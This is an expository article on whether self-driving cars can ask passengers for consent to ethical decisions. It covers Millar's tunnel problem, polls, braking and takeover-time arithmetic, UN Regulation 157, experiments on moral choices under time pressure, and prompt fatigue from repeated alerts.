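# Why Self-Driving Cars Cannot Ask Passengers About Every Ethical Decision, and What Designers Can Do Instead

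## Passenger consent and the tunnel problem

A self-driving car, or autonomous vehicle, is a car whose software steers, brakes and accelerates for part or all of a journey. The way the software drives also affects who is put at risk. A car that gives a cyclist extra room moves closer to oncoming traffic, and a car that brakes hard for a pedestrian puts its passengers at risk of being hit by a lorry behind. Human drivers make these trade-offs constantly, mostly by reflex, while engineers who write driving software make them in advance for every car that will run it. Since about 2014, philosophers, lawyers and engineers have argued over whether passengers should have a say, since they bear some of the risk.

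A doctor normally needs a patient's consent before treating them. Applying the same rule literally to a self-driving car would mean per-event consent, in which the car asks its passenger to approve or choose its action each time an ethical decision arises. This is impractical because many events end before anyone could answer, and the rest are too numerous to ask about. The reasons for wanting passengers to have a say still hold, though, and they are usually presented through a thought experiment about a tunnel.

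### The tunnel problem

Jason Millar, who then taught robot ethics at Carleton University, described the tunnel problem in *An ethical dilemma* (2014), published on the robotics news site Robohub. A person is riding in an autonomous car along a single-lane mountain road towards a narrow tunnel. Just before the entrance, a child tries to run across, trips, and blocks the lane. The car must either go straight on and kill the child or swerve into the wall beside the tunnel and kill its passenger.

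The tunnel problem comes from the trolley problem, which Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. In the trolley problem, someone must choose who dies under a runaway trolley. The person choosing is in no danger in the familiar trolley cases, but one of the two possible victims in Millar's case is the car's passenger, and his argument depends on that difference.

The tunnel problem led Millar to ask how the car should react and who should decide how it reacts. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015) names three groups that might decide: the consumers who buy the cars, the manufacturers who program them, and the governments that may regulate what manufacturers can offer. Newspapers in 2014 wrote a lot about the first question but very little about the second, perhaps because it seemed obvious that the car's designers should decide. Millar thought nobody could legitimately answer either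 question without considering the other.

### Why Millar thinks the passenger should choose

He begins by arguing that the choice outside the tunnel is an end-of-life decision for the passenger, and that it remains deeply personal even if hitting the wall would only injure them.

Next, he holds that the choice has no single correct answer. A designer who makes the car always hit the child, or always sacrifice the passenger, treats an unsolved dilemma as solved and can only pick arbitrarily.

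Hospitals face questions of this kind every day, and it is settled that the patient answers them. A patient with cancer decides whether to have chemotherapy, and a dying patient decides whether staff should attempt resuscitation if their heart stops. The doctor knows more and may well have a firm opinion, but the patient bears the consequences.

In medicine, breaking that rule is called paternalism, which means making a personal decision for someone without their consent, for their supposed good. Physicians practised it routinely until the later twentieth century, and some lied to patients as a matter of principle. Knowing how to program a car does not give a designer the authority to decide how its passenger should die. Millar concludes that a designer who fixes the outcome of a tunnel problem is acting paternalistically through software, which he calls "paternalism by design".

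He wants to protect passengers' ability to choose, and does not predict what they would choose. A very old person might always give up her life for a child, an animal lover might steer into the wall to spare a deer, and most people might refuse to swerve at all.

### The defibrillator and the moral proxy

Millar (2015), in *Technology as Moral Proxy*, reached the same conclusion from the case of a medical implant. In hospitals, a moral proxy is a person, often a relative, who makes decisions for a patient who no longer can. Canadian and American courts expect the proxy to choose what the patient would have chosen. Relatives find this hard because they have to separate their own wishes from the patient's, which they only partly know. An ideal proxy would convey the patient's wishes without making any decisions of their own.

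Millar suggests that a device can occupy this role. His example is Jane, a fictional patient whose story he adapted from real accounts. Her heart can suddenly enter a lethal rhythm, so surgeons implant a defibrillator, a small unit that monitors her heartbeat and shocks her heart when the rhythm becomes dangerous. After three uneventful years, she is in a meeting at work when she feels what seems like a horse kicking her in the chest, and then several more kicks. The device has delivered seven series of shocks. Her doctors tell her that it performed perfectly and saved her life.

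Without the implant, a colleague would have had to call an ambulance and a paramedic would have had to decide to resuscitate Jane. The defibrillator takes over both the decision and the act. If Jane no longer wants resuscitation when she is nearer the end of her life, the device will shock her against her wishes unless she can switch it off. Whether the device is on or off therefore settles a moral question, and Millar infers that a switch under the patient's control is an ethical requirement of the design, as much a requirement as its batteries and leads.

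A moral proxy in this wider sense is a device that carries out a moral choice on behalf of whoever set it. In *Proxy Prudence*, a paper for a 2014 conference on robot law and policy, Millar had already proposed asking of any such device on whose behalf it was acting and on whose behalf it should have been acting.

In a hypothetical case, a man called Steve is in the car outside the tunnel. If Google's engineers have programmed the car to protect its occupant whenever it is not legally at fault, it acts as Google's proxy. Steve may believe that he ought to risk his own life for a child, in which case the car will save him against his conscience. Millar also holds that excluding Steve from the decision is paternalistic even when Google's rule matches what he would have wanted. If that is right, a manufacturer could not solve the problem by surveying its customers and installing the most popular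 answer.

### Two objections

In the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *The Tunnel Problem*, Oxford philosopher Roger Crisp challenges the premise that tunnel problems have no right answer. Millar accepts some limits on what people may choose, since he thinks it absurd to let someone run a program that swerves only to avoid males. Crisp asks why personal commitments should count only within such limits if nothing makes one answer better than another. He prefers the simpler view that a right answer exists but nobody yet knows it. Leaving the choice to individuals might still be a sensible response to that ignorance.

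Crisp also argues that ignorance about what is right can favour swerving. Many people think that driving on and killing the child might be wrong, while very few think it wrong to swerve and die. Someone who wants to minimise the chance of doing wrong should therefore swerve, and by the same reasoning, other things being equal, designers should program every car to swerve for an innocent child. One reader replied that because people picture a driver who volunteers, few object to swerving, but few would condone forcing the sacrifice on anyone. The reply seems right, and it again raises the question of who should decide whether the car swerves.

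Another reader of the same post raised a more damaging objection, which is that the medical analogy leaves out the child. A patient who refuses chemotherapy decides only about their own body, and Jane's defibrillator shocks only Jane. The reader suggested a closer comparison, in which two patients need the same organ and the doctors let one of them decide who gets it.

Millar's argument does not answer this objection. The medical model fits a passenger almost perfectly when she sets the car to swerve, because she is giving up her own life, but when she sets it to go straight, she is sacrificing someone else's. The analogy therefore gives good support to a right to sacrifice herself, and much weaker support to a right to save herself by letting the car kill the child. It still counts against letting the designer decide, since the designer has no better claim to sacrifice either life. But lawmakers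 could say that they act for both the child and the passenger, and the comparison with Jane does not rule out letting them decide.

### What one poll found

The Open Roboethics Initiative, a think tank that studies the design and regulation of robots, put both of Millar's questions to the public. Robohub (2014) published the open invitation on 10 June, and its *If death by autonomous car is unavoidable, who should die?* (2014) reported the results within two weeks. On the first question, 64 percent of respondents said the car should go straight and kill the child, and 36 percent said it should swerve and kill them instead. Nearly half, 48 percent, found the question easy, and the two groups were about equally sure of their answers.

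The second question produced the figures below. The reasons come from a follow-up analysis, Robohub's *My (autonomous) car, my safety* (2014).

| Who should decide | Share of respondents | Most common reason |
|---|---|---|
| The passenger | 44% | People should be free to make such life-and-death decisions (55% of reasons) |
| Lawmakers | 33% | They can decide fairly and impartially (30%) |
| Manufacturers or designers | 12% | They have the expertise (63%) |

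Together, 77 percent wanted either users or legislators to decide, but these two groups disagree with each other. Someone who says "my car, my decision" has little in common with someone who wants one standard set of rules for all cars, except that neither picked the manufacturer.

The sample was small and mostly male, with 93 men and 20 women, and 43 percent of respondents were between 25 and 34. They were readers of a robotics site who chose to take part. Millar helped to write the poll, and his article arguing for the passenger's choice linked to it, so some respondents may have read one side of the case just before they voted. Even a random sample of 113 people would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points on either side of the 44 percent, which is too wide to tell whether more people prefer passengers to decide than lawmakers. The gap between lawmakers and manufacturers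 is larger than chance would easily produce among 113 people, but the makeup of the sample remains a problem. The percentages in the last column are based on even fewer answers. About 14 people chose manufacturers, so 63 percent of their reasons amounts to eight or nine answers.

Wording also affects answers, and the poll's respondents were told that they were the passenger. Zackova and Romportl (2018), in *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption*, tested this kind of framing in an online survey of 430 Czechs. They randomly assigned respondents to imagine either sitting in the doomed car or voting in a referendum on how all such cars should behave. They concluded that the referendum version gave less biased answers and recommended it for public consultations.

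The poll's respondents were mostly young men interested in robots, so it can't show what share of the public holds each view. Few of them wanted to leave the matter to manufacturers, and the rest disagreed about who should decide instead. The poll is still useful because researchers have asked Millar's first question more often than his second. In *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022) tabulated thirteen earlier surveys and simulator studies on crash choices. They recorded what respondents thought the car should do and, in two studies, which car they would buy.

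### Millar's concession, and settings instead of questions

In the article that introduced the tunnel problem to Robohub's readers, Millar acknowledged that technical and practical constraints would sometimes prevent designers from asking passengers for an explicit choice in an unavoidable crash. He added that asking for input in all scenarios "would create unreasonable barriers to design" and would keep society from the technology's other benefits, including fewer crashes. He thought some preferences were not serious enough to justify a question, and he proposed what he called a proportional approach, which would reserve passenger input for the decisions that warrant it.

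This weakens his position less than it might seem to. Jane, or someone acting for her, sets the device beforehand, and it acts on that setting when her heart fails, without asking her to approve each shock. In his 2015 version of the tunnel case, Millar likewise accepts that the computer will make the decision if it has to come within milliseconds, and asks only that Steve should have chosen the rule. The substitute for per-event consent is thus an ethics setting, a rule or weight fixed before an event that determines how the car trades one person's risk or interest against another's.

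That leaves open who fixes it, and Bracanović, in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, distinguishes three regimes:

- Under a *personal ethics setting*, the individual passenger or owner chooses. Payne (2014), in *Robot cars with adjustable ethics settings*, reproduced a Wired passage with some examples: one customer has the car value his life above all others, another has it count all lives equally and minimise harm, and a third has it minimise her legal liability and costs.
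- Under a *mandatory ethics setting*, the law requires the same setting in every car.
- With *no ethics setting*, the car has no rule for choosing one human life over another. It can still brake and steer to avoid a collision. It just does not rank the people it might hit.

Bracanović assumes that personal settings are mostly selfish and that the mandatory setting is impartial, for example by always saving the greatest number. These assumptions are best kept separate from the definitions, because a passenger can choose self-sacrifice, as 36 percent of the Robohub respondents did hypothetically, and a parliament could require every car to protect its occupants. His list also omits the arrangement Millar was attacking, in which the manufacturer picks a rule and neither the law nor the customer has any say. Mixed arrangements are possible as well, and *Autonomous Vehicles and Ethical Settings*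 defends one in which the law requires default settings that users may adjust within limits.

### Drivers on standby and passengers

Millar usually calls the person in the car "the driver", although in the tunnel problem that person is not driving. Whether anyone is depends on the level of automation. SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, distinguishes six levels:

| Level | What the car does | What the human does |
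|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief emergency help at most | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Drives, with assistance |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road constantly and remains responsible for the driving |
| 3 | Drives itself under certain conditions | May look away, but must take over when the car asks |
| 4 | Drives itself within set limits, such as one city, and can bring itself to a safe stop | Nothing, within those limits |
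| 5 | Drives itself wherever a person could | Nothing |

The important distinction for consent is between automation levels 3 and 4. At level 3, the human must be ready to take over, which means staying awake, fit to drive and within reach of the controls. At levels 4 and 5, the human can be just a passenger, who may be drunk, asleep or a child, and the car may have no steering wheel.

Passengers also may not own the car. Millar's 2015 article gives the choice to "owners (or passengers)". That works for Steve, who is in his own car, but not for a taxi, where the company that owns the car and the customer may want different things from it. Some vehicles carry no one. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023) cites a safety report in which Nuro, a maker of driverless vehicles, points out that such a vehicle can prioritize the safety of people outside over its contents. At the entrance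 to Millar's tunnel, it could swerve into the wall without harming a passenger or having to ask one.

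## Whether there is time to ask

A car with a passenger on board can use her answer only if it arrives while something can still be done. Designers can check this for any event. They take the time from the moment the car recognises the event to the last moment at which a useful action can begin, and subtract the time the passenger needs to notice the question, understand it, decide and answer:

*time to spare = time before the last useful action − (notice + understand + decide + answer)*

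If the result is negative, asking uses up the time in which the car could have acted.

### A child twenty metres ahead

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) when a child steps into the road 20 m ahead. On a dry road, full braking slows the car at about 8 m/s². Braking distance is speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, or about 12 m here. If the car brakes at once, it stops about 8 m short of the child.

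The car can travel only those 8 m before it must brake. It covers them in 0.57 seconds, so full braking has to begin within that time of the child appearing. If the passenger needs two seconds to answer, the answer comes 1.4 seconds too late. The car would travel 28 m in those two seconds and would already have hit the child at full speed, a collision that braking immediately would have prevented. Even a one-second wait leaves only 6 m for braking, and the car strikes the child at about 35 km/h.

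The real margin is smaller still, because the software takes time to recognise a child and the brakes take time to build up pressure. On a wet road, where the car can decelerate at only 5 m/s², the braking distance grows to 19 m and the margin shrinks to a twentieth of a second.

The car could brake while it asks, and braking is a natural default, but the answer would come too late to matter. From 50 km/h the car stops in 1.7 seconds. If the child is far enough away, the car stops before the passenger has answered, and she has nothing left to decide. If the child is too close, the car hits the child within those 1.7 seconds. The same is true at any speed, because a braking car that hits someone standing in its path always does so before it could have stopped, and even from 130 km/h a full stop takes only 4.5 seconds.

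At town speeds, a genuine tunnel problem leaves less than two seconds for the whole exchange between car and passenger. There is more time only when the car cannot brake properly. On ice, where it might slow at only 1 m/s², it would need 96 m and 14 seconds to stop, but it would also have little grip for steering, so it might have little choice to offer the passenger.

### How long drivers take to respond

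Two seconds was an assumption, and the largest body of evidence for replacing it comes from level 3 cars, whose drivers must be ready to take over. Takeover time runs from the car's request to take over until the driver's first deliberate control input. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles on the subject in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. They count an input as deliberate once the driver turns the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way.

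They found no single takeover time that fits all situations. In an earlier meta-analysis they draw on, average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds across studies. Reports from four manufacturers, covering 1,143 takeovers in real vehicles, gave averages between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. Some takeovers take much longer than average, so a system designed around the average driver would fail many people.

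The review lists 23 factors that affect takeover time, including drowsiness, the urgency of the situation and what the driver was doing beforehand. In one experiment, young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.6 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.5 seconds in heavy traffic. In another, drivers who had been reading took 3.6 seconds if young and 4.3 if old.

A time budget is the time the car gives the driver to take over, and it has to last beyond the driver's first touch of the controls. Researchers recommended budgets of 5 to 15 seconds, and experimenters most often used 7. On average, the recommended budget left about six seconds after the driver had responded. Drivers given too little time respond quickly but drive badly, while those given far too much may mistake the request for a false alarm and ignore it. A car that asked its passengers moral questions well in advance would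 also run the risk of being ignored.

In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, the same team (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) tested how much time drivers want. In a driving simulator, 57 people worked on a memory task while the car drove itself along a motorway at 100 km/h. The car asked them to take over seven seconds before it would have hit an obstacle. Each person did this nine times, in different traffic and with easier or harder memory tasks. Everyone avoided the obstacle, but most wanted more time. Performance and comfort were best when five or six seconds remained after the driver had resumed control, and further time added little.

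The researchers propose an adaptive time budget: the car predicts how long this driver will take in this situation and adds a buffer of five to six seconds. They checked the idea only by calculation, against people's stated preferences, and nobody drove with it. They say it is mainly for situations that are not time-critical. They write that if another vehicle suddenly cuts in, the car should request a takeover or take evasive action immediately, because there is little room to give the driver enough time.

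Simulator results may not hold on real roads. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 recordings of drivers taking over from level 2 systems, and analysed 6,206 in which the driver carried on in lane or behind another vehicle. These drivers were already supposed to be watching the road, and most took over without being asked, so the recordings don't measure how long drivers take to respond to a request. They do show that danger can keep growing after a driver takes over. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5 percent of these, the shortest time left before impact, calculated at the current closing speed, was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the time left reached its minimum about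 1.2 seconds after the switch-off on average.

These people were in the driving seat and able to drive, and none of them answered a moral question. It was usually obvious that they should steer round the obstacle or slow down. A passenger may not be fit to drive, and she would have to work out who is at risk before choosing between them. Her task is easier in one respect, because she would only have to speak or press a button and the car would carry out the manoeuvre. She would not need most of the six-second buffer that drivers need for steering and braking.

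Takeover time therefore roughly measures how long people take to notice and respond, including some of the time they need to understand the situation, but it leaves out moral deliberation. For an alert adult, two or three seconds is a reasonable estimate for everything except deciding, and that is already longer than the time available when the child is 20 m away.

### The ten-second rule on motorways

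Regulators have had to decide how long a level 3 car must wait for an answer. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car on roads where pedestrians and cyclists are prohibited and a physical barrier separates opposing traffic. The version that came into force in January 2023 allows speeds of up to 130 km/h.

When such a system can no longer continue, it issues a transition demand, the regulation's term for a request that the driver take over. The warning must become more insistent within four seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the car performs a minimum risk manoeuvre, stopping in the safest place it can reach. It may not start that manoeuvre until at least 10 seconds after the demand began. Mercedes-Benz gives its drivers 10 seconds, according to the simulator paper by Liang and colleagues.

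For an event that the car knows about in advance, such as its motorway exit, the car has to issue the demand early enough to stop before the event even if nobody answers. At 130 km/h it travels 361 m during a ten-second wait. The manoeuvre that follows should normally slow the car by no more than 4 m/s², and stopping at that rate takes another 163 m. A car that kept up 130 km/h while it waited would therefore have to ask more than half a kilometre ahead. The regulation permits the car to slow down during the wait, which shortens that distance.

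The one express exception to the ten-second wait is a severe failure of the system or the vehicle, such as a loss of power or brakes, after which the car may begin the minimum risk manoeuvre immediately.

A separate rule in the United Nations regulation covers imminent collision risks, defined as situations where the car could avoid a crash only by braking at 5 m/s² or harder. The car must then carry out an emergency manoeuvre by itself, without waiting. If the driver tries to switch the system off, the car may delay doing so until the danger has passed. In the earlier example, the braking needed to avoid the child would reach that threshold within a tenth of a second of the child appearing, although the regulation does not cover streets where children might step out.

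Under the regulation, the car asks for help when it reaches the limits of what it can handle, and acts alone when it is about to hit something. The regulation covers control of the vehicle, not consent, but asking for consent at each event would run into the same constraint. The ten seconds is the minimum time the car must wait before it stops trying to hand over control. Some problems may not be detectable ten seconds ahead, and for unplanned events the regulation requires the car to ask for a handover as soon as it detects them.

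### What hurry does to a moral choice

Even when a passenger has just enough time to answer, her answer might be a poor guide to what she wants. Psychologists have tested this by giving people dilemmas with short and long time limits.

The shortest time limit comes from *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* (Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues, 2017). Its 105 participants wore virtual-reality headsets and sat at the wheel of a car on a suburban road. Obstacles, including people, animals and objects, emerged from fog in one or both lanes, and participants used the arrow keys to choose a lane. Each participant made nine choices with four seconds to decide and nine with one second.

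Trials with an empty lane gave a simple measure of mistakes, since nobody has a reason to hit something when the other lane is clear. Participants hit the obstacle in 2.8 percent of these trials when they had four seconds to choose and in 12.0 percent when they had one. The design implies about a hundred such trials at each time limit, so these rates represent roughly three mistakes and twelve. Choices were also harder to predict when participants had less time. A statistical model that gave each obstacle a fixed value predicted 92 percent of the four-second choices and 81 percent of the one-second choices.

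Running out of time does not explain all the mistakes, because people who ran out of time would have stayed in their lane, and participants switched into the wrong lane as often as they wrongly stayed in it. Sütfeld and colleagues say they cannot tell whether people's moral preferences are really less clear-cut when they are hurried or whether the extra mistakes explain the whole effect. Either way, a car could not rely on such answers. These participants also had an easier task than any real passenger would, because they knew a choice was coming, had practised with the keys and were looking at the road.

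Having only five seconds to decide can change people's answers. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* (Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues, 2019) reports seven studies, five of which set time limits. In the first, 807 Americans saw a picture of an autonomous car that had to kill either a pedestrian or its own passenger, and had either 5 or 30 seconds to choose between them. Of those given 5 seconds, 21.5 percent chose to sacrifice the pedestrian, compared with 36.5 percent of those given 30 seconds.

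That comparison is flawed because the researchers excluded people based on how quickly they answered. The survey software let people overrun the limit, so the researchers removed anyone in the hurried group who took more than about seven seconds and anyone in the unhurried group who took less, a quarter of the sample in total. This partly undoes the random assignment, because the unhurried group loses its quick deciders, who may differ from everyone else in other ways.

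The seventh study avoided this. The researchers brought 128 people into a Danish laboratory, enforced time limits of 5 or 60 seconds, and repeated any dilemma that someone failed to answer in time. Each person made 84 choices, imagining themselves as the passenger for a third of them, the pedestrian for a third and an onlooker for a third.

| Imagined viewpoint | Sacrificed pedestrians, 60-second limit | Sacrificed pedestrians, 5-second limit |
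|---|---|---|
| Onlooker | 50% | 39% |
| Pedestrian | 43% | 32% |
| Passenger | 58% | 55% |

Time pressure again made people more likely to spare the pedestrian. But the shift was smallest for people who imagined themselves as the passenger, the person a self-driving car would ask. In the first study, people taking that viewpoint had shown one of the larger shifts, from 42 to 23 percent. The laboratory figures deserve more weight because nobody was excluded for answering too fast or too slowly. Still, the 10,752 choices came from only 128 people, so the results are less precise than they would be with that many independent choices.

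Tolmeijer, Arpatzoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, found a shift in the same direction with a much looser time limit. They showed 406 people online eight crash scenarios each and let them choose to swerve, continue or state "no preference". Swerving spared the pedestrians and put the passengers at risk. About half of the respondents had 15 seconds per scenario, and the rest had no limit. Based on the published counts, the hurried group chose to swerve in 64 percent of its answers and the unhurried group in 61 percent. The difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.047), and a similar analysis of choices to continue falls just short of significance. In both groups, nearly one answer in five was "no preference", so some passengers would have no instruction to give however long the car waited.

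A smaller experiment, *Pulling the lever in a hurry* (Del Popolo Cristaldi, Palmiotti and colleagues, 2024), found no shift. In it, 53 students read 60 life-and-death dilemmas, most of them variations on the trolley problem. They read each scenario at their own pace and then saw a proposed action that would kill one person to save several. One group had 8 seconds to read the action and accept or reject it, while the other had no limit. In dilemmas resembling the original trolley case, students chose to kill one person to save more in 71 percent of hurried choices and 68 percent of unhurried ones. In dilemmas that required using someone's death as a means, the figure was 22 percent in both groups. But with about 25 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a large effect and could easily have missed one as small as Tolmeijer's.

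The researchers also examined whether impulsive people respond differently to time pressure. Impulsivity made no clear difference to what people chose. It was related only to how quickly they answered, and only when there was no time limit. In that condition, people who reported more racing and intrusive thoughts took longer. Del Popolo Cristaldi and colleagues describe mixed results from earlier experiments on time pressure. Most found that hurried people were less willing to sacrifice one person to save several, but some found the opposite and others found no effect.

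The effect of hurrying seems to depend on how little time people have. With one second to answer, people are less consistent, though slips of the hand may account for all of the inconsistency. With 5 to 15 seconds, there is little sign of random error, but the two experiments about cars found a shift towards sparing pedestrians, though its size is uncertain. A passenger who had to answer quickly might therefore give up her own life slightly more often than if she had time to think.

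The most useful comparison for judging consent would be between a person's hurried answer and the same person's considered one, but the published results of these experiments don't include it. Sütfeld and colleagues tested each participant under both time limits but pooled everyone's choices, and the other three experiments gave each person only one limit. A group can shift by three points because a few people changed their minds in one direction, or because many changed in opposite directions and nearly cancelled each other out. In the second case, far more passengers would get an outcome they did not want.

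### How much time a considered answer takes

The experiments also help to estimate how long people take to decide, which takeover studies leave out. The students without a time limit took about 10 seconds on trolley-like cases and 9 on the others. Those times include reading the proposed action but not the scenario before it. In a pretest for the crash survey, 15 people averaged 15.5 seconds per picture. Even with 15 seconds to answer, the hurried group in the main survey ran out of time in 90 of 1,584 cases, or about one in eighteen.

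A considered answer from someone who is awake and paying attention therefore takes about 10 to 15 seconds. The figure is rough because reading text on a screen is slower than glancing at a road, but a real emergency would be more confusing than a tidy picture. The distances below show how far the car would travel during different waits if it did not slow down.

| Time allowed | Where the figure comes from | Distance at 50 km/h | Distance at 130 km/h |
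|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | Shorter limit in the experiment by Sütfeld and colleagues | 14 m | 36 m |
| 2.7 s | Mean takeover time in the review by Liang and colleagues | 38 m | 98 m |
| 5 s | Shorter limit in the studies by Frank and colleagues | 69 m | 181 m |
| 10 s | Minimum wait in the United Nations regulation | 139 m | 361 m |
| 15 s | Limit in the survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues | 208 m | 542 m |

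The car also needs room to act once it has the answer. At 50 km/h, it would have to recognise the problem 151 m away to wait 10 seconds and still be able to stop. It cannot detect a child stepping out from between parked cars that far ahead.

### Events that leave enough time

Three classes of event leave enough time to ask the passenger. One consists of events known before the car reaches them, including anything that depends on the route. A passenger can deal with these minutes ahead or before setting off.

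Other situations are visible from far away. If a car travelling at 50 km/h detects roadworks 400 m ahead, it can wait about 25 seconds before braking and still stop gently. Bad weather and missing lane markings, which the United Nations text lists as unplanned events, may also give this much notice, and the car can gain more time by slowing down.

In the remaining class, the car has stopped or can safely stop, for example behind a delivery van that it could pass only by crossing a solid line. Waiting there delays the trip and may annoy the drivers behind, but no collision is imminent. The car can ask a human what to do in slow situations like this.

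Whether there is time to ask depends on how the particular event unfolds, not on its category. The same list of unplanned events includes a load falling from a lorry. The load might be lying in the road half a kilometre ahead, or it might land directly in front of the car.

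## How many decisions and how many people consent would have to cover

A car stopped behind a delivery van has time to ask its passenger what to do. But decisions like this come up throughout an ordinary journey, and asking about all of them would take up much of the ride. Even if the passenger answered every time, she would be only one of the people whose safety was at stake.

### Ethical choices in ordinary driving

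The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich worked with engineers at Stanford's Center for Automotive Research. He expected to discuss whose life a car should save, but they spent their meetings on how a car should approach a pedestrian crossing. In *The everyday ethical challenges of self-driving cars*, written after a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, he argues that crosswalks, turns and intersections raise harder and broader ethical questions than fatal dilemmas do. These situations come up on every trip, while most drivers will never face a tunnel problem.

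Suppose parked cars hide part of the pavement near a crossing. The more a self-driving car slows down, the safer any hidden pedestrian is, but the later the passengers arrive. Himmelreich points out that a car going faster than walking pace cannot avoid a child who runs out at the last second, yet nobody would accept travelling at walking pace. Any useful speed therefore exposes pedestrians to some risk to save the passengers time. In Himmelreich's words, "Algorithms become policy", since engineers have to set this balance for every car that runs their software.

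Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, also looks beyond crashes. Santa Clara University listed "everyday decisions that create or transfer risk" among the subjects of one of his talks. A clear example is where the car drives within its lane. In a lane 3.5 m wide, a car 1.9 m wide has 1.6 m to divide between its two sides. Moving ten centimetres away from a cyclist on one side brings it ten centimetres closer to the traffic on the other. The cycling news site road.cc reported that Google's car gives cyclists extra space at some theoretical risk to its occupants.

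A self-driving car's position in its lane can shift risk onto strangers. In *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020), transportation researcher Noah Goodall discusses a Google patent that describes a self-driving car in the middle lane of a motorway, with a large lorry on one side and a small car on the other. The self-driving car moves away from the lorry and closer to the small car, presumably because hitting the small car would do less harm. The difference is tiny on any one trip, but over millions of miles Goodall expects lorry drivers to have slightly fewer crashes than drivers of small cars. None of these drivers agreed to the change.

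Many considerations can bear on a manoeuvre as routine as overtaking a cyclist. For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experts on automated vehicles, 12 from universities and 6 from industry. The experts watched a video of a self-driving car taking a passenger to an important meeting. The car would reach the office in 20 minutes if it kept its speed, but it had come up behind a cyclist travelling half as fast. Solid double yellow lines prohibited overtaking, although the opposite lane was empty. The experts consistently put safety first and were more flexible about the traffic rule. From the interviews, the researchers identified 13 categories of reasons that a car should take into account. The study can't show how often such choices arise or what passengers would agree to.

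When the oncoming lane is busy, a car behind a cyclist has to either wait or risk a collision. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) compared driving programs in a simulation based on real traffic, in which a car was 3.2 seconds from reaching a cyclist and the oncoming lane was congested. The standard program steered sideways to pass, risking a collision with the cyclist or with oncoming traffic. A program trained to take account of the risk to others stayed behind the cyclist, which would have delayed its passengers.

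### Forty questions in twenty minutes

Nobody has counted these choices on a typical ride, so these figures are assumptions. Suppose an ethical choice comes up every 30 seconds of the 20-minute commute, and the passenger takes 5 seconds to answer each prompt. She would receive 40 prompts and spend 200 seconds answering them, a sixth of the journey. In city traffic averaging 25 km/h, she would get one prompt every 208 m, which is a low rate for a street with crossings, parked cars and cyclists.

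Five seconds may be too short, because people in the experiments on crash dilemmas took about 10 to 15 seconds to give a considered answer. A question about passing a cyclist might be easier. The table shows how the total changes with both assumptions.

| Time per answer | One prompt a minute (20) | One every 30 seconds (40) | One every 15 seconds (80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 100 s (8% of the ride) | 200 s (17%) | 400 s (33%) |
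| 10 s | 200 s (17%) | 400 s (33%) | 800 s (67%) |
| 15 s | 300 s (25%) | 600 s (50%) | 1,200 s (100%) |

The prompts would also burden passengers beyond the time it takes to answer them. A passenger who has to look up every half-minute cannot sleep or do much work, and sleeping and working are two of the main reasons to let a car drive. At 40 prompts per ride, someone who commutes both ways 220 days a year would get 17,600 prompts a year.

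The number of prompts depends on how the designer divides driving into decisions. Speed and position in the lane change continuously, so no natural point separates one decision from the next. A designer could ask less often by combining choices, for example by asking once how much room to give all cyclists on the way to work. But the answer would then be an ethics setting rather than consent to each decision.

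### What repeated prompts do to attention

Hospitals and software companies have long interrupted people with prompts. When a doctor prescribes by computer, the system may warn that the drug interacts with another or that the patient is allergic to it. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 percent of such alerts. Many alerts are irrelevant to the patient and overriding them is often correct, so these figures don't prove that clinicians stopped paying attention.

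Better evidence comes from comparing how the same clinicians respond to few alerts and to many. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System*, analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians. Clinicians became 30 percent less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder during a patient's visit, and a further 10 percent less likely for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats. Overall workload made no difference, and acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. Patients who trigger many reminders tend to have more complicated illnesses, which may explain part of the pattern.

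Consent dialogs on computers are closer to what a car would show. In *Trained to Accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) tested 12 versions of a consent dialog on about 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. More users accepted the dialog when it looked more like a software licence agreement, and fewer did when polite wording stressed their freedom to refuse. More than half responded in under eight seconds, too quickly to have read the text. Böhme and Köpsell inferred that years of licence agreements had taught people to click "accept", but they did not control how many earlier agreements each user had seen.

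In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues followed people for three weeks as they installed apps on their phones and saw warnings about the private data that some apps requested. Participants heeded the warnings less and less, but the decline was much slower when the warnings' appearance kept changing.

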